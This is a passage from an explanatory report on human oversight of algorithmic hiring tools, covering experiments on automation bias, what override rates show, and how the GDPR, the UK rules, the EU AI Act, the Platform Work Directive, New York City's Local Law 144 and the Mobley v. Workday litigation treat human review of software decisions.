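Some evidence from personnel selection suggests that people like this order. Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, had 122 participants complete five rounds of a selection task. Some saw an automated ranking of the applicants before reading about them, some saw it afterwards, and some got no ranking. Those who saw it afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select people grew faster. Greater satisfaction and confidence don't show that their decisions were more accurate, and in the French experiment the recruiters with the highest opinion of themselves were the easiest to mislead. But managers may be more likely to follow a procedure they like.

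The drawback of judging first is time. Langer and colleagues point out that a ranking shown afterwards can't save any reading and may add some. Judging first is therefore more realistic for a panel with a few finalists or a manager rating a team of ten than for a recruiter with 600 résumés.

### Advice only where the manager needs it

Another approach is to change what the software recommends, and when. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a recommendation does harm when the software's prediction is uncertain and the manager is afraid to contradict it, so withholding the recommendation in such cases can help. They tested a related idea in an online hiring game, described in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024).

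The 1,083 participants each decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants, some good and some bad, and had a chance of a $2 bonus for a correct decision. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted. All of the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of those in communications. The algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Someone who used either the job or the personality type perfectly would be right 76% of the time, so the two were equally informative.

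| Advice | Types A / B / C / D / E | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.5% | |
| Best guess for all applicants | no / hire / hire / hire / hire | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same, but silent on B and C | no / – / – / hire / hire | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best guess for non-engineers | no / hire / hire / hire / no | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, but silent on B and C | no / – / – / hire / no | 80.1% | 28.2% |

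The first kind of advice was the algorithm's best guess for everyone of a given type, which is what a designer would normally build. With it, participants did no better than the algorithm alone. The most successful advice differed only for type E. Across all jobs, at least half of type E applicants were good, but most of those who were not engineers were bad. The researchers therefore had the algorithm recommend against all type E applicants and relied on participants to ignore this for engineers, whom everyone knew to be good, which they mostly did.

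Withholding ordinary advice on types B and C raised accuracy from 76.2% to 78.8%. When the advice was already aimed at the difficult cases, withholding some of it lowered accuracy slightly, but the difference was not clear. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people do worse when advice is too complicated.

The participants had an easier job than real managers. They could see a chart of the whole applicant pool and the rule behind every recommendation, and they knew for certain that all engineers were good. They also had no boss to answer to, so they had little reason to fear contradicting the software. An employer would have to find out where its managers judge well on their own before it could target advice at the other cases. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning this from the mistakes people make without advice, which requires a record of unaided decisions and their outcomes that few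 employers are likely to have.

### What an override rate can show

Counting how often managers override recommendations is much easier than measuring their attention. But it isn't safe to infer rubber-stamping from a low override rate, or either healthy independence or a failed tool from a high one.

Prison officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, in only 3.2% of cases, according to a report that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk reoffended. The officials' low rate of disagreement may be a failure of oversight, but they probably didn't know the 18% figure and may have had no way to tell which high-risk prisoners would reoffend. Changing a rating also required a colleague's approval, so agreeing was easier. The low rate could reflect inattention, lack of information or the extra effort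 of disagreeing, and each would need a different remedy.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. In the hiring game, participants made the fewest overrides with the advice that produced the least accurate decisions. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters overruled the weaker tool almost twice as often as the better one and were about equally accurate with both. In the first mock-trial experiment, 125 of 150 people overruled the AI's wrong verdict, but only 58 gave the right one. The other 67 counted as overruling it because they changed its "high" or "low" to "medium".

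A hypothetical example shows how little the rate reveals. Three managers each receive 200 recommendations, of which 170 are right.

| Manager | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 170 (85%) |
| Overrides well | 30 | 20 | 10 | 180 (90%) |
| Overrides badly | 30 | 5 | 25 | 150 (75%) |

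The second and third managers both override 15% of recommendations, but the third does more damage than the first, who may not be reading anything. To tell the second and third apart, the employer has to know which recommendations were right. Rather than wait to see how new employees turn out, it could mix in test cases with a known flaw, as the experimenters do, and check whether managers catch them.

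Override rates are more useful when the employer breaks them down. The employer has reason to question a manager whose overrides nearly always help applicants of one background, or one who accepts 300 recommendations in an afternoon. Time spent is also an imperfect measure of attention, since the slower recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were not clearly more accurate.

Employers can also ask for written reasons, as Kuncel and colleagues proposed. Weak evidence suggests that giving reasons makes people look harder. In the experiment with German and Turkish applicants, participants who rejected the final selection had to say what they would have given more weight, and they were more likely to report the bias than those who were satisfied. But they may have been dissatisfied because they had already noticed the bias.

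If only overrides require a reason, agreeing becomes easier than overriding, and McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that managers will agree more often, including when they shouldn't. Asking for a reason in a random sample of all decisions would be fairer, because managers would sometimes have to explain why they accepted a recommendation too.

### The applicants nobody reviews

Even a manager who is attentive, independent and well informed can correct only the cases they see. Suppose 600 people apply for a job, and software removes 450 before the manager opens the file. No human reviews those 450, whatever the company's policy says. If the manager overrules the software on 15 of the remaining 150, the employer can report an override rate of 10%, but the manager has changed the outcome for only 2.5% of applicants.

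The manager can also correct only one kind of error, which is letting through people who shouldn't have passed. Say 60 of the 600 would do the job well, and the filter passes 45 of them and removes 15. The manager can't rescue any of the 15, and the records don't show that good applicants were removed. If the scores contain a penalty like the one in the German experiment, an applicant who loses 10 points may fall below the cut-off. The manager will then see a shortlist with fewer Turkish names, but not the wrong scores that removed the others. Participants in that experiment faced a similar limit, since they could move the sliders as much as they liked, but the researchers had fixed the final selection in advance.

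An employer could estimate roughly how often the filter removes good applicants by having a recruiter read a random sample of the rejected applications. If the recruiter reads 45 of the 450, the sample will contain 1.5 of the 15 good applicants on average, and about one time in five it will contain none, so the estimate would have to draw on several vacancies. Sampling would do little for the good applicants who were rejected, since nine out of ten of their applications would still go unread.

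## What does the law require of the human decision-maker?

Many laws restrict what software may decide alone, so an employer may have to keep a human override even if it neither persuades managers to use the software nor improves their decisions. Under these laws, it matters a great deal whether the person with the final say actually makes the decision or just approves what the software recommends.

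### When does a decision count as automated?

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as much. An employer may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example of such a decision.

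The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR seems to let employers avoid its limits on automated decisions by having a recruiter glance at each score and click "reject". Lawyers had long worried about this, the barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed part of the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit-scoring agency involved. A lender turned down a woman with a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had reached that score. The agency described its method in outline, kept the inputs and weights secret, and pointed out that lenders made the decisions. But the German court handling the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was therefore itself an automated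 decision. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, since the agency would not have "decided" anything and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that scores applicants for employers, but it is harder to apply to hiring than to lending. A bank can lend to everyone with a good score, while an employer with one vacancy and 200 applicants rejects 199 of them. Nearly every low scorer will be rejected even if the manager never looks at the scores. A better test would be whether low scorers ever reach an interview.

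The ruling also gives employers that want to keep their tools outside Article 22 a legal reason to welcome overrides, including bad ones. The credit score counted as a decision in its own right because lenders nearly always followed it. But a manager who nearly always follows a good formula usually predicts job performance better than one who often departs from it.

### The drivers in Amsterdam

The best-known case of human involvement that was only a formality concerns Uber drivers, mostly British, whose accounts the company closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that a specialised team investigated each case and that two employees had to agree to close an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as genuine human involvement. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and described the employees' role as little more than symbolic. Uber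 had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and there was no sign that anyone had talked to the drivers before deciding.

The two courts looked at the same procedure, so having a review step doesn't by itself determine whether an employer has met the legal requirement. Having two reviewers helps little if both see the same flagged file and neither hears the driver's explanation. The appeal ruling also required the company to show that its reviewers had done something, which is difficult for an employer whose only record is a click.

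### What makes involvement meaningful?

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 in its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

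UK employers may now let software make most significant decisions alone if they tell the people affected about the decision and let them make representations, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft requires a reviewer who has real authority, understands the basis of the software's output and can challenge or override it. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, adds that the reviewer must be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. An appeal after the rejection email is one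 of the safeguards, but it doesn't make the original decision a human one.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO also talked to more than 30 employers about their hiring. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many of them probably make solely automated decisions. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most had thought their tools only supported decisions, so they had not put the safeguards in place. *Recruitment rewired* can't show how common the problem is, because the ICO did not audit the employers and relied on volunteers, who presumably had less to hide than other employers.

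A tool counts as decision support only if a person is meaningfully involved in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage. In the ICO's *Key findings*, employers had most trouble with this when rejecting people. One company, for example, gets about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Reading each for 30 seconds, about as long as the slowest group of recruiters took in Dell'Acqua's experiment, would take 83 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person. Legal tests usually mention authority and competence before time, but at this scale it is harder for an employer to give recruiters enough time to review applications than to give them the authority to override the tool.

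The ICO does not count every automatic rejection as a decision. If a form asks whether applicants have the right to work in the UK and removes everyone who answers "no", the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating them, whereas scoring them for "potential" is an evaluation. This distinction is sensible for work permits, but the same reasoning applies to any qualification the employer calls a requirement. An employer that turned a weighted score into a list of yes-or-no requirements might reject the same people without any of the safeguards, although discrimination law would still apply.

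### Duties for the person in charge

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI for recruitment, performance evaluation, promotion, task allocation and dismissal as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop them. The design must also allow that person to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

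None of this binds employers yet. The obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new date is fixed and companies should not count on another delay. It also describes a transitional rule under which a system already on the market before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore use an older tool for years without having to appoint a competent overseer under the Act.

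The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker or close their account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a human review of significant decisions, and the platform has two weeks to reply. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. That protection addresses the problem in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a manager who knows better follows the software for fear of blame.

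EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have implemented parts of the directive, 444 reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). The European Commission can now take late governments to court, but for now most of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers don't have these rights in national law.

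### The United States and the Workday case

US federal law gives job applicants no general right to a human decision in hiring. Discrimination law applies whether a person, a formula or both made the choice. In many claims, a plaintiff need not prove intent and can instead show that a practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, which lawyers call disparate impact.

The leading case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and was rejected for all of them. He alleges that Workday's AI discriminates by race, age and disability. One of the tools in dispute compares an application with the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend candidates, because its AI can't reject an applicant without the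 employer's participation. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument because Mobley claims that the AI participates in the decision, which software can do without rejecting anyone automatically. Her order let applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the nationwide classes that the plaintiffs want for all their claims. It argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine the decisions job by job. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday also argues that applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from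 the nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Workday's argument has a strong precedent. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. The Court also noted that applicants who had all taken the same biased test could sue together, a passage Judge Lin quoted in her order. Rejected applicants can therefore combine their cases more easily when a score is applied uniformly than when managers depart from it in different ways. Few people can afford to sue alone over one lost job, so overrides can protect an employer or vendor in court even if they rarely correct errors.

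Some states now have their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination and required them to tell workers and applicants when they use it in employment decisions. Its definition of AI includes systems that only make recommendations. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, likewise cover software that helps a human decide.

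### How an override can take a tool outside the law

Several of these rules apply only when software replaces or dominates human judgment, so an employer can avoid them by giving a person the final say, at least on paper.

| Rule | Tools covered | Does a human with the final say take the tool outside the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Those that decide alone | Yes, if the involvement is real and the score doesn't largely settle the result |
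| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Those that decide without meaningful human involvement | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | AI for hiring, evaluation, promotion and dismissal | No, if the tool profiles people |
| Platform Work Directive | Those that make or support decisions about platform workers | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Those that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion | Yes, if the score doesn't outweigh the other factors |
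| California privacy regulations (from January 2027) | Those that replace or substantially replace human decisions | Yes, if the reviewer understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision |
| California civil rights regulations | Those that make or facilitate decisions | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | AI that predicts, recommends or decides | No |

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use a covered hiring or promotion tool to have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law does not require human review. The city's regulations cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

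Suppose an employer combines a software score, an interview and a work sample. If the weights are 40%, 30% and 30%, the score outweighs the other factors and the employer needs an audit. If each counts for a third, no audit is needed. If a manager considers all three and decides without a formula, there are no weights to check, although the score may influence the manager more than anything else. The law most clearly covers employers that use an explicit formula, even though formulas usually predict better and are easier to inspect.

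Few employers seem to have concluded that the law applies to them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their managers' discretion put them outside it, and their websites don't show which.

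The city also missed possible violations. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly when applicants don't know that software has scored them.

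The AI Act has a similar exemption for tools that do not materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare a file for a person to assess. But the exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, and a score predicting how well an applicant will perform is clearly profiling. Lawmakers can remove most of the incentive for a nominal override by basing coverage on what a tool does to people rather than on who makes the final decision.

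### Can people do what these laws expect?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress officials' freedom to depart from its advice, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. He also thinks such policies make flawed tools look safe enough to use and shift blame from those who built and bought the tools to the officials who use them. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that their form of oversight works, and that the public then have a chance to reject the plan.

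Green wrote about governments, but the personnel experiments mostly support his doubts. In some of them, people followed recommendations they thought were poor, so the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for may not be enough to prevent this.

Others accept much of this but would keep human oversight. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers can be effective if they have the power to change the outcome, enough information to judge it, control over their own behaviour, and the intention to do the job properly. The Amsterdam appeal depended largely on whether the overseers had enough information. The legal tests barely cover intention, although a manager with the authority, competence and time to override may still do so for a bad reason, such as wanting to spare an employee a low rating. Johann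 Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, would treat overseers as democracies treat officials, without relying on their good character, and suggests safeguards such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons.

Green's criticism is strongest for routine review, in which a person looks at the same data as the software and has to guess where it went wrong. It applies less to a review requested by the affected person, who can supply facts that the software lacked. A driver might explain why a trip looked fraudulent, or an applicant might point out that the software misread a career break. The UK's safeguards and the Platform Work Directive's right to a review both allow this. None of the personnel experiments tested whether such reviews improve decisions, and the reviewer may still accept the software's assessment. A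 review on request also helps only people who know that software assessed them and who object. New York's two complaints in two years suggest that this group may be small.
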